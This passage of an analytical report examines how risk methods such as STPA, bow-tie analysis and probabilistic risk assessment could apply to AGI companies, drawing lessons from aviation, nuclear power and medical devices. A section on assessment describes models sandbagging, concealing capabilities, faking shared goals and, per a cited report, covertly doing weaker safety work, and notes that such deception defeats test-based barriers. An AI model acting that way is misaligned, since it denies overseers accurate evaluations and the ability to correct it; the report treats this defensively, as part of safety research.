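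They also found that one named role, an executive-level safety officer, can widen a model's use by authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but they found no named role with the authority to narrow that use.

Cutting back early use of a model takes different information from allowing it. The officer has to know what the model can do today to allow early use, but cutting it back depends on someone who keeps watching afterwards and receives bad news quickly. Whoever grants permission can presumably withdraw it in practice, but if the documents do not give anyone the job of watching, an outsider cannot tell whether bad news would reach a person who can act on it.

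A company may have an owner for each task and not disclose it, so the researchers do not claim that these arrangements are missing in practice. They asked companies to disclose the elements missing from their published structures or explain why those structures make sense without them.

Their generic company is also a composite of several developers' documents, so a rule that only one of them has published could hide a gap at the others. A single company's documents might therefore look worse than the composite. Some details will have changed, since the researchers used version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and the company had reached version 3.4 by July.

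They defined all six losses from the company's point of view, such as losing intellectual property or control of its own code. They acknowledge that this "appears to understate the stakes", and treat harm to society as a loss in a larger system outside their analysis. This kept the work manageable, but it left the people with the most to lose out of the diagram.

Their STPA produced scenarios much like the one about the release committee. In one, an oversight team correctly sees that it should shut down an AI agent, but the company's decision procedure is so slow that the order comes too late. They used FRAM to describe how the same policies govern developers, AI agents, code review and monitoring. If the company gradually relaxes those policies for productivity, all four weaken together.

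They had expected a lack of public information to limit the work more than it did. An outsider needs little access to notice that a document names nobody who can pause a model. Finding out whether such a person exists takes candid answers from people inside the company. The formal answer might be "the safety officer" even if everyone knows that the officer would call the chief executive first. FRAM needs the most access because its users are meant to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work.

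### What an analysis costs

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that STPA takes less work than its reputation suggests. His main evidence is Google's pilot on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Finding these defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

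Mylius takes these figures from a 2021 Google document by Falzone and Thomas. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so the figures come from people who favour the method. The figure of four incidents is also a judgement made in hindsight. Engineers who know which outages happened can recognise the defects behind them more easily than engineers who must choose which problems to repair from a long list of possible ones.

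Google kept using STPA, which is some evidence that it found the results worthwhile. Its engineers wrote in the USENIX article that an analysis takes "engineer-weeks of work" and that they had found hundreds of scenarios before they could cause outages. They fixed some quickly and made larger changes as part of the company's normal planning.

A smaller Google project is more comparable to the release committee because it dealt with an organisation. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes an analysis of an internal programme that selected training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over roughly four months, which came to about 50 hours of work in total. They found that some divisions took little part in the programme and that the divisions' representatives lacked support, and they clarified who was responsible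 for what. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "not exhaustive". A similar effort might be enough to show an AGI company that nobody is responsible for reopening an approval, but the company could not then claim to have found every way a release could go wrong.

STPA also takes time to learn. Google began teaching it in 2021 with a class of 40. According to Holthaus, the company's instructors later found that two days was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. A three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google then began building a course of short recordings with homework, so that people could start an analysis while they learned.

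This happened at a company that wanted its staff to use STPA and gave them instructors and examples from their own work. A company that merely allowed STPA should probably expect less. But at least one AGI company, Google DeepMind, has experienced STPA users in its corporate group because Google owns it, so a lack of expertise would be a weak excuse for not using the method there.

Mylius proposes that AGI companies start with a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first. They would interview colleagues who know the system well, compare the results with what the company's existing methods had found, and record the cost. He also recommends a trial that uses information from developers, so that the control structure matches a real system. The interviewers would need access to people outside their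 own team, and those people would need time to talk. Both are unlikely if the company schedules the interviews in the two weeks before a launch.

### Would two analysts agree?

Carlucci and colleagues think different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, because each has to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to inspection. They did not measure how much the results would differ.

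The count of about 50 gaps is a poor measure of how badly AGI companies govern themselves, because another team might split the same problems into 80 gaps or group them into 20. Specific findings are much more reliable because anyone can check them against the same documents, for example by looking for the person who can pause a model.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger case for STPA, writing that in many comparisons it found every scenario that older techniques found and many more, at much lower cost. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether two teams using STPA would find the same things. Specialists also still dispute how much the method adds, as Koessler and Schuett noted.

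Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that expert judgement may suit severe risks from AI best, because there is little data on them and numerical methods can fail when nothing similar has happened before. That's a fair defence of using expert opinion, but it doesn't help a company decide which experts to believe. A sensible precaution would be to have two teams draw the control structure separately and then compare their drawings. If one team thinks the committee can halt a release and the other thinks only the chief executive can, the company has found an important disagreement about who holds that power before the main analysis begins.

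### Giving the work to a language model

STPA might take much less time if language models did most of the analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool to do this. An engineer supplies a written description of a system, and a language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each entry with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Ten controllers with three commands each would produce 120 entries, because there are four types of unsafe control action.

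The tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system when run with models from five vendors. Someone still has to check which of these describe real problems.

Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record of how they reached a result. The researchers therefore ran STPA on the tool itself and derived 29 rules for it. In a test on 20 cases designed to provoke mistakes, the 21 rules that govern the content of an analysis raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. The tool also stops engineers from emailing a report with unresolved errors unless they record a justification, a safeguard that depends on someone reading the justifications.

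When the tool first compared two models' analyses, it reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. For most kinds of entry, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher when the researchers compared meaning instead of shared words. Some disagreement between human analysts may also be a matter of wording. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because different models often make the same mistakes.

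Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to help examine the documents behind their governance findings and to suggest loss scenarios. They checked the work on the documents by hand and warned that using a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

A language model can do the analysis faster than a human team, but it needs just as much access and candour. It starts from a description written by somebody at the company. If that person writes that the release committee receives full evaluation results, the model will treat this as true, even if the committee actually gets a one-line summary. Tetteh and colleagues treat a tampered-with description as a hazard for their tool, and an over-optimistic one could do similar damage without anyone intending it. An analyst who interviews the evaluators might learn that the company cut their testing from six weeks to two, if the evaluators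 feel safe enough to mention it.

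## Do the methods fit systems that nobody designed in detail?

An AGI company could have candid staff and an excellent safety culture and still get little from these risk methods if they don't work on AI. Bow-tie analysis and STPA come from industries in which engineers design a machine part by part. The developers of an AI model choose its data, computing power and training procedure, but training then sets billions or trillions of internal numbers that no person wrote. Touzet and colleagues call such models "grown" and point out that developers have no complete blueprint of their internal logic.

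### No specification to deviate from

Several older techniques search for departures from a design. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes a quantity such as the flow in a coolant pipe and asks what could cause no flow, more flow or less flow, and what the consequences of each would be. The team knows from the design drawings how much coolant should flow, and so what counts as too little. Nobody has such drawings for a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the most advanced AI can strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems.

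Companies write specifications of how a model should behave, but these describe what the developers want from training. An engineer can calculate the flow through a pipe from the properties of the pump and the pipe, but nobody can use a specification to work out what a model will do with an unusual request.

Some of the worst harms might involve no malfunction. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) distinguish hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A model that correctly explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen is a hazard of competence. Their method starts from a list of the model's characteristics, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can access, rather than from a design. Assessors take one characteristic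 at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold the others fixed, and ask which harms become possible. They defend this broad but shallow coverage as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

STPA has less trouble here because it starts from losses. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated checker decides which of a model's answers users may see. The unsafe control action occurs when a user disguises a request for instructions for a biology experiment and the checker approves the answer. The human override comes too late. An analyst can describe this without knowing how the checker works inside, but explaining why it approved the answer is much harder. An engineer can trace a stuck valve to corrosion, but with the checker may be able to say only that the disguised request got through.

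### No record of failures

AI models also have no track record from which to calculate how often they cause catastrophes. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because very few reactor cores have melted. They used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of ordinary parts. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US report, was the first to apply PRA systematically.

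In an example with invented numbers, a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling then has to start. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one shared valve. Each pump fails one time in 100, so both fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent (0.01 × 0.01). The valve sticks one time in 1,000. The cooling therefore fails about 11 times in 10,000 (0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011), and the core overheats about once in 900,000 years (0.001 × 0.0011 = 0.0000011 per year).

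The calculation also shows where to spend money. The valve accounts for about ten-elevenths of the risk, so adding a third pump would reduce it very little, while adding a second valve beside the first would cut it by about 90%.

A real assessment covers thousands of such sequences, including ones that involve human error. Engineers then estimate whether the containment would fail and what a release would do to people nearby. PRA became much more influential after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that earlier analyses had struggled to predict.

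Engineers need this kind of calculation because they cannot confirm very low failure rates by observation alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight-hours without such a failure.

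For AI, the calculation fails at the first step. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can easily divide a modern model into working parts, as engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. Without parts, there are no failure rates to multiply. Even if there were rates, they might not stay constant, because developers retrain models and a model may find unanticipated ways to reach a goal. Unlike pumps, attackers also adapt. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, 100 failed phishing attempts against an AI filter help the attacker design the next one.

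A safety programme can work without probabilities, however. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. Because nobody can verify probabilistic estimates, the Navy does not use them to certify a submarine and instead requires evidence from observation, measurement or testing, for example that the hull withstands a given pressure. An AGI company can produce such evidence about its own procedures, such as whether the release committee received every test result, but not about everything its model might do.

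### Estimating in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a version of PRA that uses rough ranges instead of precise probabilities. Assessors break a scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each, given the steps before it. In a simple case, they multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors would count this as partial evidence for the relevant step and consider how closely the test resembled real use.

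The assessors then choose one of nine likelihood bands, from about one in ten or more down to less than one in a trillion, and one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and use the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

Multiplying rough estimates produces an even rougher one. Suppose the assessors give each of the three steps a probability of one in ten, for a combined probability of one in 1,000. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from one in 37 to one in 27,000, a range of more than 700-fold. UK nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Those limits are only a factor of 100 apart, so an estimate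 as uncertain as the one for AI could range from unacceptable to broadly acceptable. The errors may not cancel out, because a team that is optimistic about one step will probably be optimistic about the others.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that two teams using their method might get different results, that people are poor at telling low probabilities apart, and that the method cannot fully deal with risks nobody has thought of. In 2025 their workbook was still an early version in initial user testing. They also consider it crucial that assessors are competent, honest and free of conflicting incentives. An employee whose bonus depends on a launch could choose the lower of two plausible bands, and nobody could prove the choice wrong.

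Numbers are more useful where AI makes an existing harm worse. Ziosi and colleagues describe later work that applied a related approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk, using the situation without AI as a baseline. Nobody has a comparable baseline for losing control of an AI system.

### Capabilities that appear after the analysis

A model can gain abilities after its developer has finished assessing it, because users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it further. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest building a margin for this into the analysis. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training that uses over a tenth of the original computing power. If the model improves by more than the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety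 case.

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that companies define in advance what triggers a new assessment, such as a major update, a newly discovered way to exploit the model, or a sudden jump in its measured ability to deceive. They want a named person responsible for starting the assessment.

The margin depends on a forecast. If prompts and tools improve twice as fast as expected, a margin meant to last a year lasts six months, and a review scheduled for the twelfth month comes six months late. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the model after release and be willing to report that the margin is gone while customers are paying for the product. So this objection is largely about the company. The remaining technical problem is that the model could have a new ability that none of the measurements cover.

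### Models that behave differently under assessment

Unlike a hull in a pressure test, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, for example by deliberately performing badly (sandbagging). Touzet and colleagues warn that risk modelling could become less useful if models did this routinely.

Sandbagging is a serious problem for any bow-tie that relies on testing as a barrier. Under the rules that Johnson and colleagues summarised, a barrier must be independent of the cause it guards against. A test is not independent of a model that conceals what it can do. Touzet and colleagues' sketch of a bow-tie for losing control of an AI agent has this problem. One cause is a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and one preventive barrier is testing for abnormal behaviour. Another barrier in the sketch, a limit on computing resources, is more plausibly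 independent because it doesn't rely on the model revealing anything.

STPA can account for a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in tests, since it already considers what happens when a controller receives false feedback. An analyst can ask what the release committee would do if the test results understated the model's abilities, and how the committee would find out. It could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, provided somebody has that job. But the analyst still could not tell whether a particular model was sandbagging. Companies should also take care when a model performs the analysis, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on safety research.

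### The charge of unreasonable confidence

If tests can miss dangers, a company that relies on them should say how much danger might remain. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that leading developers do not. It covers the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published the essay in 2025 as the authors' own view.

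Collman and colleagues object partly to the wording. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as applying to models that "pose" severe risks, where Collman and colleagues would have written "we assess to pose". A test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that the model has none. If the tests miss one, the company will leave out the extra safeguards and believe it has followed its policy.

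Collman and colleagues also object to companies leaving out risks they do not understand. In one policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it considered that capability too poorly understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a company that understands a risk poorly should give an estimate with wide uncertainty. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including from threats nobody has thought of, and the risk that remains after all safeguards. They argue that even a guess would do, because others could then criticise it. They suspect that companies avoid such figures because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers.

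The argument about tests holds whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The suspicion about motives is harder to support, because companies also have a legitimate technical reason to keep risk estimates out of release decisions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered these estimates too unreliable to determine such decisions. They recommended that companies set limits on acceptable risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. They also warned that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

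These positions are compatible, because a company could publish a rough estimate and the reasoning behind it for outsiders to challenge, without using the estimate to approve a release. The frameworks that Collman and colleagues criticised date from December 2023 to March 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy.

### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 conclude

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI developers can adapt the classical tools, including bow-ties and STPA. They also compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probabilities with pass-or-fail requirements. An aircraft, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. But AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees, because nobody can list all the credible accidents or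 show that a model will stay within a given boundary. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for work on AI systems that developers can prove safe. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, which is stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion.

Ziosi and colleagues offer better evidence on whether the technology is the main obstacle, because they classify each open problem by type. Some exist because experts lack consensus, and others because AI conflicts with established risk management. The rest are failures to apply what experts already agree on. Of the ten problems they list under risk planning, five are conflicts and five are failures to apply agreed practice. Of the eleven under risk analysis, five reflect a lack of consensus, four are conflicts, and only two are failures to apply agreed practice. Those two concern making outside assessors truly independent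 and getting companies to monitor their models thoroughly after release.

The list is only illustrative, so these counts are a rough guide. They do suggest that the technology is a bigger obstacle to measuring risks than to deciding which risks to consider and what to compare them with.

Companies increasingly judge a model by how much risk it adds relative to something else, such as a competitor's model. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the previous one, each step looks small, but the risk more than doubles after eight models (1.1⁸ = 2.14). A principle in European transport regulation avoids this by requiring that new systems add no risk compared with the existing state of the art. An AGI company could adopt a fixed baseline without understanding how its model works internally.

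### Which methods survive the objections

Precise numerical estimates aren't possible because there are no failure rates to base them on. Sandbagging and later gains in capability can also make a rough estimate too low. Estimates given as bands are still useful for ranking scenarios, especially for harms with a historical record, such as cybercrime.

A bow-tie diagram needs no probabilities, so a team can draw one for a system without a track record. The team doesn't need a specification either, as long as it can name the undesired event and its main causes, as it can for stolen models or evaded rate limits. A capability that appears later may introduce a new cause, but the team can add it to the diagram in a regular review. The method fails when nobody can foresee a cause, or when a model can behave deceptively in the tests that the barriers depend on.

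None of the four objections rules out an STPA of the company itself. People designed the release committee, and an analyst can compare its written rules with what actually happens. Organisational lapses are common enough to study, since Anthropic found several in a single year of its own practice. Companies change, but their staff can report the changes. People, like models, may behave differently when somebody is assessing them, but the remedy is a better culture.

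## What surrounds the methods in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices?

In all three industries, people outside the company can check whether a safeguard still works, and some of them can penalize the company for ignoring what they find. A hazard analysis therefore depends less on its author's goodwill.

### Aviation: confessing to somebody who cannot punish you

In the US, airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours matters because a manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner that fails to satisfy the FAA. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturers' own engineers approve technical data. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied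 other industries for lessons about oil drilling, praised this as a way to share experts. That judgement looks worse since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is independent of the FAA and cannot write rules or fine anyone. It recommends changes, including changes at the FAA, and US law keeps its findings about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

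One of its investigations led to aviation's best-known reporting system. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

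The FAA wanted to collect such reports, but pilots had a reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised this, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System from April 1976.

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with their name on a detachable strip. An analyst reads the report, may call the pilot for more detail, and removes anything that could identify them. NASA sends the strip back as a dated receipt. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA does not use these reports against the people who send them. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

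The receipt matters if the FAA learns about the mistake another way, such as from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, was qualified to fly, and has no other recent violation. Pilots who make an honest mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it quickly, even if their airline has a poor safety culture.

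The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, according to a NASA briefing, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because a rise in voluntary reports can mean either more mistakes or more trust in the system. Reporting is also uneven across groups. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260.

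NASA has issued about 8,150 safety alerts from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. Many of the other reports go into a public database that researchers can search. NASA credits the reporting system with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. NASA has no estimate of the lives saved and says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

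The oil spill commission reports that major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by more than 95%, but jet engines and better navigation account for a large share of that drop.

### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors

The nuclear industry also failed to share the lessons of a near miss. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve 18 months earlier. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had seen the danger but failed to get a clear warning to other plants.

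The presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, on top of stricter government rules. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The oil spill commission described how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how people worked across departments. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. It shared useful lessons with all the plants after removing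 the site's name.

Outsiders see much less of AGI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They want auditors to interview staff and periodically examine safety culture.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. Later, at a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

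A poor grade also meant higher insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, could see the grades and charged highly rated plants less. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each reactor site, and only this company sells it. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would risk losing its cover. No utility had ever tried this, so membership was officially voluntary but close to compulsory in practice.

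The Price-Anderson Act, a US law of 1957, gives operators another stake in each other's conduct. Each site carries $500 million of insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the shared pool is about $15 billion.

A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so this company would pay at most $247 million a year for more than six years.

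It is hard to show that this threat changed anybody's behaviour. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, which their ordinary cover could easily pay, and no US accident has drawn on the shared pool. Congress had created the pool in 1975, with a much smaller contribution of $5 million per reactor, but the utilities started inspecting one another only after the accident. The law also protects operators by capping what they owe. The oil spill commission gives a broader explanation for INPO, which is that an accident at the worst plant could threaten every company's business.

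Peer pressure also had limits. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case made INPO's reputation, but it took more than two years and a regulator that could close the plant.

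INPO also didn't prevent later failures of safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that often criticises the industry, links severe safety problems at Millstone and Davis-Besse to workers' fear of raising concerns. Both plants belonged to INPO at the time. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, the public can't check how often it gives good grades to plants where people are afraid to speak up.

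By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year and had cut its collective rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that modellers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 credited INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told him that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Plants could therefore make money by becoming safer, which surely made INPO's advice easier to accept.

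The improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone, because the NRC changed its rules over the same period and every utility joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, attributes two decades of improvement to the utilities' culture, the NRC, INPO and risk-based regulation, among other factors.

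### Medical devices: a file that has to be reopened

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to keep a risk management file. A reviewer should be able to trace each hazard to its estimated risk, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work, and the risk that remains.

In an invented example, a pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein, and a nurse who means to enter 5 millilitres an hour types 50. The manufacturer estimates how likely this mistake is and how badly it could hurt the patient. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and finally warnings and training. The manufacturer sets a maximum rate for each drug, tests the limits, and records why the remaining risk is acceptable.

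The riskiest medical devices need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold, which usually requires clinical evidence. For many devices of moderate risk, the manufacturer only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Small differences can add up over a series of such comparisons, which is also a weakness of comparing each AI model with the previous one.

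Suppose the limit blocks some legitimate doses, so nurses at one hospital get used to overriding it, and a patient is seriously injured. The hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days, and must also tell the FDA if a patient dies. The manufacturer has 30 days to report the injury to the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury.

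ISO 14971 then requires the manufacturer to check whether the new information changes its risk analysis. Here it does, because the file describes the limit as working when nurses routinely switch it off. Keeping a risk document accurate depends on candour more than any other kind of adoption does, and in this case the law requires people outside the company to report problems.

Hospitals don't always report problems with medical devices. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, but staff still have to realise that a device contributed to the harm, and may fear blame if they say so. The manufacturer also has to believe the report, which the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was slow to do in the 1980s.

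### Does a good culture make a plant safer?

Accident investigators often blame a poor safety culture, but they judge the culture already knowing that an accident happened. A fairer test is to measure safety culture at many plants, including those without accidents, and see whether plants with better cultures perform better.

For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed randomly chosen workers at 63 US nuclear power sites, 97% of the total, in the summer of 2010. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and one for INPO. They got 2,876 usable responses. Workers rated statements on topics such as whether they were afraid to report their own mistakes and whether safety took priority over production.

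The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. The table shows six of the measures. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | (−0.21) | −0.36 |
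| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | (−0.22) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | (−0.11) | −0.31 |
| Injuries to staff | (0.01) | (−0.25) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them shows that the culture score accounts for about 7% to 20% of the differences between sites on these measures. This is a moderate relationship, similar to what earlier studies found in other industries.

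This doesn't show that culture caused the difference. Workers answered the survey in mid-2010, after some of that year's shutdowns, and people at a plant that is running well may think better of its managers. The 2011 results avoid this problem only in part. A plant with newer equipment or a richer owner might have had both happier staff and fewer shutdowns in both years.

Some of the performance measures also overlap with culture. One, for instance, counts problems that NRC inspectors attributed to causes such as poor decision-making, so an inspector who disliked a site's culture could have attributed more problems to those causes and made the correlation stronger. Some results did not last. Sites whose workers rated their training highly had clearly fewer emergency shutdowns in 2010 (−0.46), but the correlation had almost disappeared by 2011 (−0.09).

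Morrow and colleagues state that their study cannot establish cause. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) nevertheless cite it as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site only once, so they did not observe any site's culture improving.

Studies that follow people over time give mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin. Workers in groups that valued safety became more motivated and behaved more safely, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year. But the groups' attitudes to safety did not predict accidents directly. This fits the idea that culture affects accidents through what people do, which would make its effect harder to detect.

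The nuclear study also compares fairly good cultures with slightly better ones. The average score was 5.61 out of 7, and every site had the same regulator and belonged to INPO. The study can't show how an organisation without a regulator or INPO membership would perform, and it covers too short a time to show whether culture prevents events as rare as meltdowns.

Offshore drilling allows a cruder comparison of the conditions companies work under. From 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. It could not separate the two, but the figures are a good reason to doubt that a company has the same safety culture everywhere it operates.

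Even if a safety culture does make organisations safer, companies would still need to know how to build one. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in a review written with guidance from NRC staff, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture. The evidence is strong enough to justify taking a bad survey result seriously, but it does not give an AGI company a tested way to build a safety culture.

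### Mostly built after disasters

| Institution in the US | Started | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | 1958 | A collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people |
| SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme | 1963 | The submarine Thresher sank with 129 people |
| NASA's reporting system | 1976 | TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain |
| FDA review of medical devices before sale | 1976 | The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women |
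| INPO | 1979 | Three Mile Island's reactor partly melted |

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within 54 days of losing the Thresher, but institutions usually take much longer to become effective. INPO needed most of a decade to show that it could force out a utility's management.

The methods often came before the culture. Nuclear engineers had probabilistic risk assessment four years before Three Mile Island and 11 years before the term "safety culture". An AGI company that adopts the methods first would therefore be doing roughly what the nuclear industry did. But in 1978 a regulator could already close a utility's nuclear plants, and the industry still did not change until after an accident.

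These institutions can also weaken. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year and that the White House now reviews its draft rules. The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's approach.

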